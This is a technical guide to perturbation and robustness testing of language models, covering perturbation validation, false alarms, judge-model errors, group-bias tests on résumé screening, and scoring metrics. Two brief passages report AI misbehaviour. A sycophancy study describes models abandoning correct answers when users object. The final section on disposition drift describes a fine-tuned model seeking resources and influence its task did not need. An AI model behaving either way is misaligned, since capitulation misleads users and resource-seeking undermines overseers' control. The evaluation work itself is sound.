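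In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a robustness benchmark covering text and images, people reviewed every altered text and confirmed that altered images were still readable. Altered sensor data received only a label check, because the numbers themselves may change. In that check, two language models had to reach the reference answer from the altered input without being shown the answer.

*DecisionRobust* also favoured perturbations that caused failures in more of the models used for selection. This makes the benchmark hard, but its failure rates no longer estimate how often an ordinary change causes a failure.

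### The meaning check for IBM's library

Because IBM's library applies only one perturbation per call, a tester can attribute a changed answer to a single named edit. This is useful only if the edit preserves the meaning. To check this, Tran had a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 313 pairs of original and altered texts three times each and decide whether the two texts meant the same thing. As a second check, Tran used software to compute the edit distance, which is the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length.

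A judge will approve nearly identical texts, so a high same-meaning rate means little if the perturber has hardly changed anything. The median edit distance, which measures how much the text changed, was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts did change. Tran also considered cosine similarity, but it correlated with the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and would have added little independent evidence.

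Perturbations marked as in scope had an average same-meaning rate of 0.67, compared with 0.15 for the content-changing perturbations used as a control. Layout, padding and equivalent ways of writing scored 1.00, and word-level edits scored 0.74. Tran attributes the low scores for character edits to how strongly they disrupt the surface text, though a human reader can still recover the meaning. The judge is also a language model that processes tokens, so it may misjudge edits that use look-alike letters a person wouldn't notice.

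The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 shows that the judge can generally tell harmless edits from harmful ones, but not that any particular perturbation is safe. All the pairs came from six source texts, of which one or two were JSON, and Tran presents the result as a demonstration that the check works. The judge also made at least one doubtful decision, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". Even so, the exercise exposed two faults in the library, which Tran corrected. Anyone using the library should repeat the check on their own inputs.

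### False alarms in Cho and colleagues' tests

The tests by Cho and colleagues are the best evidence of what happens when perturbations go wrong at scale. The outputs broke the relation 18% of the time. The researchers used ordinary code for simple edits such as swapped letters, and the language model Hermes 2 for harder ones such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also one of the three systems under test.

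When answers were free text, another model scored their similarity. Two answers counted as the same if they scored above 0.8 and as different if they scored below 0.4. Cho and colleagues had set these thresholds to retain 75% of the genuine failures in a trial sample. Terragni points out that this makes the similarity score part of the oracle, so scoring errors become test errors.

To find out how many alarms were genuine, Cho and colleagues took three broken relations from each combination of model, task and relation, and three evaluators divided them up. The paper gives the result as about 60% of 937 alarms in one place and 62% of 967 in another. For a tester who runs 1,000 pairs, the lower figure works out as follows:

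1,000 pairs × 0.18 = 180 alarms

180 × 0.60 = 108 genuine failures

180 − 108 = 72 false alarms

The observed failure rate is 18%, but the system is at fault in only about 11% of the pairs. The 11% figure is approximate because the sample weighted every combination equally, regardless of how many alarms each had produced. Earlier studies of language systems reported false-alarm rates from 0 to 57%, depending on the task and the relation.

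#### Where the false alarms came from

Faulty perturbations were the most common cause. In one case, the perturber misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, but the relation still required the same answer. There were also edits that should have changed the answer but were too small to do so.

Other false alarms arose when the software compared the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity score didn't treat two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as equivalent. In naming the relation between two people or things, 24% occurred because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Comparing a premise with a hypothesis didn't produce false alarms of this kind, since that task allows only three answers. A tester who can restrict the output to a fixed set will avoid many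 false alarms.

Repeating the tests doesn't remove the false alarms that faulty perturbations cause. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 broken pairs nine more times. Of the false alarms with a faulty perturbation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures and at most 11% of the false alarms from the comparison of outputs. This makes sense because a question whose meaning has changed will get a different answer from the original every time.

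#### What carries over to newer systems

The three models were a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, so the 18% is evidence about the method, not about current systems. False alarms could matter more with better models. Suppose a newer system makes only 20 genuine errors in the 1,000 pairs, while the perturber and the comparison still cause 72 false alarms. Of the 92 alarms, 78% would then be false. The number of false alarms wouldn't stay exactly the same, but a capable model will notice when a perturbation has changed the question and answer accordingly, which sets off a false alarm.

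Inserting words and changing capitalization produced a high proportion of genuine alarms across several tasks. Cho and colleagues suggest that developers start with such dependable relations and sort the alarms by relation and similarity score before anyone reads them.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Paraphrases can change a text's vocabulary, its grammar or both. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of change separately on 23 models. To change the vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms and told it to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. To change the grammar, they used a parser to identify the parts of each sentence and select a suitable change, such as active to passive. The same Llama model then made the change.

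| Benchmark | Task and scale | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge questions, percentage correct | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | finding an answer in a passage, word overlap from 0 to 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | open medical questions, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of language. The MMLU result doesn't fully support this, because some of the synonyms changed the content. Their example is a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so replacing their words makes them harder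 for anyone to recognize. They report no human check of the altered questions.

The difference between benchmarks fits this explanation. On SQuAD, the instructions prohibited changes to the answer in the passage, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than grammar changes. This comparison is only suggestive, because SQuAD differs from MMLU in many other ways. A cleaner test on MMLU would alter the question but not the answer options.

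The study also measured whether the models kept their order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after the synonym changes, meaning two or three pairs were reversed. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ was 0.87 after the grammar changes, or about 16 reversed pairs. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores could therefore pick a different one after a change of wording.

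Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, but they aren't necessarily more fragile. Llama 3.2 1B answered 25.7% of the original questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models generally lost less.

### A procedure for validating perturbations

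A tester can check a perturber before giving any of its output to the system under test. The tester first runs the checker on pairs of inputs already known to have the same meaning or different meanings, to find out whether the checker is reliable.

#### Control pairs

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, needed edits that changed one property of a text, such as the gender of a biography's subject, and nothing else. Two language models judged each edit without knowing which text was the original. Klein then tested the judges in several ways that work equally well for a perturbation suite:

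- *Harmless edits.* Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which a good judge should accept. One judge accepted 88% to 97% of these edits, depending on the dataset, and the other only 44% to 72%.
- *Planted errors.* Klein took approved edits and added a known fault, 50 times for each type. Both judges approved at most 10% of the texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled words. Changes to a minor fact passed in 52% to 88% of cases.
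- *Repeated judgements.* Klein showed the judges approved edits again in a new order. They approved 86% to 94% of them a second time.

Klein's rule was meant to allow changes to minor facts. Someone testing a question-answering system can't be as lenient, because a seemingly minor date or place may be the answer. The planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that would matter most for the task.

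An automatic check takes less work and uses a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) required the original and altered texts to follow from each other. Checking only that the altered text follows from the original would miss edits that delete important context, since the shorter text still follows from the longer one. The study also measured how much fluency the text had lost, to reject unnatural wording. That filter suits paraphrases but would reject most typing errors, which are supposed to look wrong.

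#### A human sample

People should then read a random sample from each perturber at each strength, using instructions that give an exact criterion. Liu and colleagues required the altered prompt to keep both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task. *Brittlebench* used a criterion that is easier to satisfy, requiring only that the expected answer was still correct and could still be worked out. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which validated perturbed reports from AI research agents, showed annotators both versions side by side with the changes in colour. Annotators could mark doubtful pairs as ambiguous instead of having to choose between valid and invalid.

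The sample limits how much of the failure rate could be spurious. If a share v of the pairs is invalid and the outputs break the relation in a share r of all pairs, at least r − v of the pairs are genuine failures, even if every invalid pair caused an alarm. For example, if raters find 8 invalid pairs among 100 and the system fails on 12% of the full set, at least 4% of the pairs would be genuine failures, provided the software compares the outputs correctly. But the estimate of v is uncertain. Finding 8 in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so invalid pairs could account for all the failures. The tester would need a larger sample or a better perturber before reporting a fault.

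#### Agreement between raters

At least two people should judge each sampled pair independently. In Liu and colleagues' study, a third person settled disagreements. The share of matching verdicts can mislead, because two raters who approve almost everything will usually match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On 210 edited restaurant reviews, one of Klein's two judges approved 44% of the edits and the other approved 69%. Both approved 41% and both rejected 28%, so they agreed on 69%. By chance they would have agreed on 0.44 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 0.31, or about 48%. This gives a κ of about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across Klein's datasets and types of edit, κ ranged from 0.06 to 0.55.

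A low κ may mean that one rater is careless or that the criterion is vague. The tester should read the disputed pairs, clarify the instructions and have the raters rate a new sample. If they still can't agree whether a perturber preserves the meaning, the tester has no basis for requiring the same output.

#### The discard rule

The tester should decide which pairs to discard before running the system, and remove both the source and the follow-up input, so that the clean and perturbed scores cover the same questions. A language model can make this decision, but it may be too strict. Klein compared two language-model judges with human labels on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. The edits that both judges approved were correct 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the whole set, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits.

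The rejected items may also be the ones that matter most. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of sentences in which only one is supposed to be grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some pairs are faulty because native speakers don't prefer the sentence the benchmark labels as correct. On an English set, language models that had to choose the better sentence caught 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

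Tang and Qu then ran ten other models on the English set and a larger French one. The filter they had chosen in advance, a model that rated each sentence separately, flagged many pairs that people considered sound. The ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the sound pairs the filter accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. In the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 were faulty. Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, but it made all of them look more accurate than they were.

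The study was about grammar, but the same thing can happen in a perturbation suite. If an unusual but valid paraphrase confuses the judge, it will probably confuse the system under test too, and discarding it hides a real failure. The label check in *DecisionRobust* carries this risk because it keeps only the inputs that two language models can still answer.

It is safer to use the language model only to flag pairs and leave the decision to people. They review the flagged pairs and a random sample of the rest, since the model may have missed some faulty pairs. If there are too many flagged pairs to read, the tester can review a random sample of them and report the failure rate with and without the unread ones.

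## Sorting the inputs and scoring the outputs

After assembling a set of valid pairs, the tester still has to choose the categories annotators will use to sort the inputs and the metrics for scoring the outputs. Either choice can reverse the conclusion about a system, even if its outputs stay the same.

### Rules, models and people as annotators

The simplest annotator is a rule, such as "has more than 15 words" or "contains a negation". A rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but it misses cases its author didn't think of. Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), sorted job qualifications by keyword. Words like "passion" and "curiosity" marked a soft skill, and words like "Bachelor's" and "PhD" marked an educational credential. Language models picked the better of two candidates 85% of the time when they differed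 in credentials and 81% when they differed in soft skills. Keyword sorting would put a phrase like "a passion for supervising PhD students" in both categories and would miss a skill described in words that aren't on the list.

A language model can sort inputs by properties that no keyword captures, such as whether a message is a complaint. Castleman and colleagues used one to read 186 job advertisements and separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones. However, the sorting model may make errors on the same inputs as the system under test. If both misinterpret an ambiguous question, the model puts a question that the system fails on into the wrong slice.

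Some categories, such as "easy for humans", describe people, so the labels have to come from people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks that are easy for humans for *Humanity's First Exam*, so they gave each of 315 questions to four people who had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They kept the 251 questions that at least three of the four solved. Difficulty ratings from a language model might have reflected what is hard for language models, though they would have taken only seconds to produce.

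### How labelling errors shrink a gap

Suppose a system fails on 10% of the inputs from group A and 30% of those from group B. The groups are the same size, and the annotator puts 20% of the members of each into the other group. The tester then observes these failure rates:

labelled A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

labelled B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

The true gap of 20 percentage points has shrunk to 12. If a share e of the labels is swapped, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A tester who has estimated e from a hand-checked sample can divide by this factor to recover the true gap, here 12 / 0.6 = 20. This works only if the groups are equal in size, the errors are equally common in both directions, and the annotator is no more likely to err on inputs where the system fails.

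Unequal groups make the problem much worse. If only 100 of 1,000 people belong to group B and the other figures stay the same, the annotator correctly labels 80 members of B but also puts 180 members of A in that group. Of the 260 people labelled B, more than two thirds belong to A, and 42 people (16%) experience a failure. The failure rate among the 740 people labelled A is 10.5%, so the observed gap is less than six points.

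This matters most for sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Banks are often not allowed to record them, as Unique and QuantPi found, so a tester may guess them from names or postcodes. The groups of interest are often small, and the guesses are often wrong. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the system's failures, they can only shrink the measured gap between groups, so a clear gap is still a warning, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the system works equally well for the real groups.

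### Changing an attribute in the same input

Even with perfect labels, a comparison of groups reflects everything that differs between them. If a screening system rejects more women than men, the cause may be the applicants' gender or their work history. A tester can separate the two by writing the attribute into otherwise equivalent inputs. This also avoids the missing data, because the tester doesn't need information about real people. But the test measures only the response to the inserted signal. A speech recognizer that works poorly for people with a regional accent would still pass a test that changes only the speaker's name.

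Castleman and colleagues built such inputs for hiring. For each job, they had a language model write a basic résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones. The better candidate in each pair had every qualification the other had and at least one more, so the right choice didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A model's criterion validity is the share of these pairs in which it picked the better candidate.

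They then made pairs of equally qualified candidates by copying the basic résumé, rewording the copy and adding a demographic signal to each version. The signals indicated Black or White men or women. Some were only names, while others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for the group. The models could decline to choose, which is the right response when two candidates are equally qualified. A model's discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declined.

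Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the résumés. The researchers read 80 pairs, removed four with minor errors and also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. They tested nine models. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Picked the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
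| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Both columns are needed, because a model that always declined would score 100% in the second and zero in the first. Llama 3.3 70B scores very well in the second column because it often declines, even when one candidate is clearly better. Gemma 3 12B almost always finds the better candidate when there is one, but it also picks a winner in most pairs where neither candidate is better.

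Averaging over pairs that differ by one, two or three qualifications also makes the models look better than they are on close calls. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% of the pairs Claude wrote and 93% of the pairs Gemini wrote. Most errors were refusals to choose, and for the median model, only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate.

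When the signals were explicit and the candidates equal, the models wrongly favoured White men in 14% of pairs and the other groups in 24% on average. When forced to choose, the models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed. The models declined less often with explicit signals than with names, so the measured bias depends on which signal the tester inserts.

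The two equal résumés differ in wording as well as in the demographic signal, so a model that prefers one wording fails the test even if it ignores race and gender. A tester can separate these effects by swapping the signals between the two wordings and running the pair again. The résumés were also synthetic. On anonymized real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity was 0.09 lower on average, though the models' ranking remained stable.

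### Overlapping groups

Sorting by one attribute at a time can miss a difference between groups completely. Suppose a recommendation system fails for 18% of younger women and older men but only 2% of older women and younger men, and the four groups are equal in size. The failure rate is then 10% for women, men, younger people and older people, so separate reports on age and sex would show no difference.

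QuantPi tested the candidate recommender on Stepstone for this kind of problem through the assurance laboratory TÜV AI.Lab. CORDIS reports that performance can seem acceptable on average and still break down within specific groups, but it gives no figures from the case. With real data, the slices for overlapping groups soon become too small to test. Inserting attributes also helps here, since a tester can write as many résumés as needed for a rare combination, but those résumés will not show how real members of the group differ in other ways.

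### Average losses

The most common robustness metric is the drop in accuracy. If a system scores C on clean inputs and P on perturbed ones, the absolute drop is C − P and the relative drop is (C − P) / C. The two can give different impressions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 on a set of professional tasks and from 34.0 to 29.7 on a set of complex software tasks. The absolute drops are nearly equal, at 4.9 and 4.3 points, but the relative drops are 5.7% and 12.6% because the model's clean score was much lower on the second set.

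A model's score on clean inputs is a poor guide to how much it will lose under perturbation. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean professional tasks, but perturbation cut Hunyuan-3-High's score by 15.5% and Qwen3.8-Max's by 43.1%. These numbers are rough, because Xu and colleagues used only 25 tasks from each benchmark. Their perturbations also go well beyond harmless variation. Some delete information that the agent must then ask for, and others replace a correct instruction with a false one.

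A drop in the success rate also doesn't show how many tokens the successful runs used. When Hunyuan-3-High completed a perturbed task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on clean tasks. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase. The increase would matter to a company that pays by the token even if every task had succeeded.

### Flips and their direction

An average drop combines losses and gains. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, first as written and then with typing errors:

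| | Right with typing errors | Wrong with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right as written | 875 | 25 |
| Wrong as written | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy is 90% with and without the typing errors, so the drop is zero, but 50 answers (5% of the total) changed between right and wrong. The typing errors made 2.8% of the right answers wrong and a quarter of the wrong answers right.

Faghih and colleagues found real cases of this. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which a model's grade for the original question differs from its most frequent grade across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 52.3% to 52.7%, while 16.5% of the questions changed grade. The possible grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some of these questions may have moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't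 affect accuracy.

The direction of a flip matters as much as the number of flips. Correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer both add to the flip rate, but only the second is a failure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven models to study what happens when a user objects to a model's answer. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. The kind of objection mattered too. How the models ranked when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost no help in predicting how they ranked when the user only expressed doubt.

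A tester with labels should report answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right. Without labels, the tester can count changed answers but can't tell whether they got better or worse. Some answers will also change because of random variation between runs, and measuring that variation requires running the unaltered input repeatedly.

### Requiring every version to be right

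People who rely on a system may care less about its average accuracy than about whether it answers a question correctly however they phrase it. Faghih and colleagues compute two limits on accuracy across wordings. A question counts toward best-case accuracy if the model answers at least one wording correctly, and toward reliable accuracy only if it answers all of them correctly. A large difference between the two means that the model answers many questions correctly in some wordings but not in others.

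Kelly and colleagues apply the same idea to wordings and repeated runs together. Their benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A single wrong answer has a large effect. With c = 5, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four right answers is 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family is the product of this value over its four questions, so it gives the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all right.

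The test covered 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers finished collecting questions in July 2026. The best five had an ordinary accuracy of 96% to 98%, but their family scores averaged only 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 questions in a row right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in a limited number of families. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

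The worst-case score depends heavily on how many versions of each question the tester includes. If errors are independent and accuracy is 99%, a system would get all of 4 versions right 96% of the time, and all of 20 versions right 82% of the time. Worst-case results are therefore not comparable between suites with different numbers of paraphrases per question. One faulty perturbation can also cause a whole family to be marked wrong, whereas it would barely change an average. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 families after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

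The variants don't always keep the same answer, so each one needs its own label. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use. People solved the original questions 90.8% of the time, so the models' 96% to 98% doesn't suggest they are worse than humans at these tasks.

### Confidence and similarity

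Accuracy can stay the same while a system becomes less confident in its answers. If the system reports probabilities, a tester can use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the system gave to the right answer, so lower is better. If a typing error reduces p from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still right, but the Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.16. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compared the two measures for six models on altered French text. Heavy keyboard errors reduced accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. One model, Gemma 3 27B, lost less accuracy with many errors than with few, even though a measure of how little probability it gave to the right answers got worse. Testers can't compute such scores through the many paid interfaces that return only text.

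Free-text answers raise a different problem, because two correct answers rarely match word for word. Similarity scores such as the cosine similarity that QuantPi used allow for differences in wording, but they can be too high when answers differ by a small but important word. "The fund may be sold to retail clients" and "The fund may not be sold to retail clients" differ only by the word "not" but mean opposite things. Before choosing a threshold, a tester should check how some pairs like this score.

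### What judge models miss

A second language model can judge whether an answer is right, which avoids the crudest errors of similarity scores. But the judge can also make mistakes, and perturbation testing works on it too. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good outputs and checked whether judges detected them. The outputs were written answers about images and images generated from written requests. Typical errors were calling a red car in the picture blue, or drawing a shadow that pointed towards the light. People reviewed every altered output, and the final set had more than 4,000.

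The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The table gives the share of planted errors that had no effect on the verdict, from the best judge to the worst.

| Judge's task | Answers about images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score one output on named criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Pick the better of two outputs | 13–23% | 32–36% |
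| Pick the better of two on named criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Score one output against a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The rows define a miss slightly differently. When judges scored a single output, they missed an error if the score didn't change. When they had a reference, they missed an error only if they gave the faulty output a perfect score. Even so, judges clearly found more errors when they saw two outputs side by side.

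That sensitivity extends to changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. Khan and colleagues also tested changes of this kind, such as paraphrasing the original answer. For answers about images, judges comparing two outputs without named criteria still preferred the original in more than 80% of these cases. Judges scoring a single output changed their score in at least half of the cases. A suite that asks a judge to compare the answer to a clean question with the answer to its misspelt version could therefore report a decline when the two answers are equally good.

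Judges sometimes described an error in their written explanation but didn't lower the score. Reading the explanations recovered only a few of the missed errors. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it generally made judges less accurate when they compared two outputs. Wording also influenced the judges. When the researchers paraphrased the reference answer, the share of errors that Gemini missed rose from 15.1% to 18.8%.

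Judges do much better when the answers are short and definite. Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each answer with a reference, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Claude considered only 3% of those possibly correct. It didn't review the answers Gemini had accepted, so the review can't show how many wrong answers passed.

Even a small grading error rate can create many false flips. Suppose a judge misgrades 3% of answers, independently for the two members of each pair. Then 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 5.8%, of the pairs will seem to flip even if the system's answers are equally good both times. That exceeds the 5% of real flips in the example of 1,000 questions. A tester should have people grade a sample of answers to clean and perturbed inputs, include some known errors in the sample, and report the judge's error rates next to the results.

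### Separating item difficulty from prompt sensitivity

*Brittlebench* measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the questions and how much from their difficulty. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under condition j, and 0 otherwise. The conditions are the clean wording and the various perturbations. The total variance of these values has two parts:

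item difficulty = variance, across items, of each item's average score

prompt sensitivity = average, across items, of the variance within each item

The second part divided by the total is the model's brittleness score. Three items under four conditions are enough to see how it works:

| Item | Clean | Typing errors | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
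| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The item averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 1/6. The average variance within items is (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 1/12. The total variance is 1/4, so the prompt's share is (1/12) / (1/4), or one third.

The brittleness score does not measure how much harm the perturbations do. A model that got each of the three items right under three of the four conditions would have an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for the model in the table. But its brittleness score would be 100%, because all its items would have the same average and item difficulty would contribute nothing. A tester should therefore report the score together with accuracy. The score also rises with harsher perturbations. Because *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, the score also includes any random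 variation between runs.

For most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for about half of the variance. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 it accounted for more than a quarter, and their total variance was lower. Wording also accounted for more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). *Brittlebench* suggests that the models have become equally competent on these benchmarks, so robustness is the remaining difference between them. Another possible explanation for very hard questions is that a model that doesn't know the answer may guess, and a small change in wording may change the guess.

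### Brittlebench's results

The benchmark applies 15 perturbations to six sets of multiple-choice questions. To check that the altered questions could still be answered, three experts read samples from the four riskiest perturbations, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions by the same criterion. GPT-5 found five in which the perturbation had destroyed necessary information, for example by splitting "greater than". It agreed with the experts on 94% of the verdicts, but it was also one of the models under test.

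The October 2026 revision gives these average losses, in percentage points, for single perturbations. The persona perturbation adds a role description to the prompt.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
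| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Typing errors lowered every model's performance, but each word had a 50% chance of receiving an error, so the losses are a poor guide to the effect of everyday typos. The effect of adding five quotation marks to each end of the text varied far more between models.

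The March 2026 version put the largest loss at about 12%, and Tran still quotes that figure. The largest loss in the revision's table is 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks. The models' clean scores also changed between the two versions, and Qwen3 8B rose from 49% to 79%, so the two largest losses come from different measurements. In the revision, a program looks for the chosen letter between set markers in the model's reply. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B to 10.7%, well below chance, which suggests that some of the loss comes from replies the program couldn't read.

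#### Rankings and combinations

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any swap among the six counts as a change, including one between models with nearly equal scores, although Tran describes the result as a reversal between two models. The best model may well have stayed the same in many of these cases. Rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, show the size of the change better. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original order was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks.

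In tests of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, applying two perturbations in succession usually reduced accuracy more than applying one, and some pairs reduced it by up to about 45%. The order often mattered, and the second perturbation rarely offset the harm done by the first. These results show that combinations can be much more harmful than single perturbations, but one model and one benchmark are too few to show how often this happens.

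Two other benchmarks required the models to write an answer instead of choosing one. On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, edits to words lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs wouldn't run even when the logic was right. On GSM8K, which consists of math problems, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 53.8% to 65.6% when the prompt contained additions such as a persona.

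#### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers might let it work out what a garbled question means. *Brittlebench* tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three word-level perturbations. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The 0.41-point difference was statistically significant but small. The analysis left out questions where software couldn't extract an answer, which may be why these losses are smaller than those in the main results. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning slightly worse when questions were perturbed.

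A newer model shows the opposite effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, replaced a letter with its keyboard neighbour in one word out of ten. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with its reasoning mode off and 14.7 points with it on, although its accuracy on unaltered inputs was about 91% in both modes. When adjacent letters were swapped instead, it lost 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on.

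Some of the loss may come from a flaw in the perturber rather than in the model. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers are the main cause of failures on GSM8K, a problem that MulTypo avoids by leaving numbers unchanged. Damaged numbers wouldn't explain why the reasoning mode lost more, since both modes faced the same kinds of error. A team that plans to deploy a model with reasoning on therefore has to test it in that mode.

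## Running the suite and separating effects from chance

A test in the right mode can still mislead if the tester asks each version of a question only once. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a system answers a question correctly 80% of the time, with or without a typing error. If the tester asks the clean version once and the misspelt version once, the chance that exactly one answer is right is

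2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

In a set of such questions, about a third of the items would flip even if typing errors had no effect. Real failures also appear in some runs and not in others, as Cho and colleagues found when they reran the pairs that had failed.

The tester therefore has to find out how much the answers vary by themselves. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the system's version and settings, and choose the main comparisons.
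2. Run the unperturbed inputs repeatedly to measure the system's own variation.
3. Run the clean and perturbed inputs in pairs.
4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.

### Versions, settings and temperature

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how retraining changes a model's behaviour, for example whether it turns down resources and influence that its task doesn't require. One version of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. This version turned down unneeded resources and influence about as often as a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 percentage points less often when it was off. A tester should therefore record the reasoning mode along with the model version.

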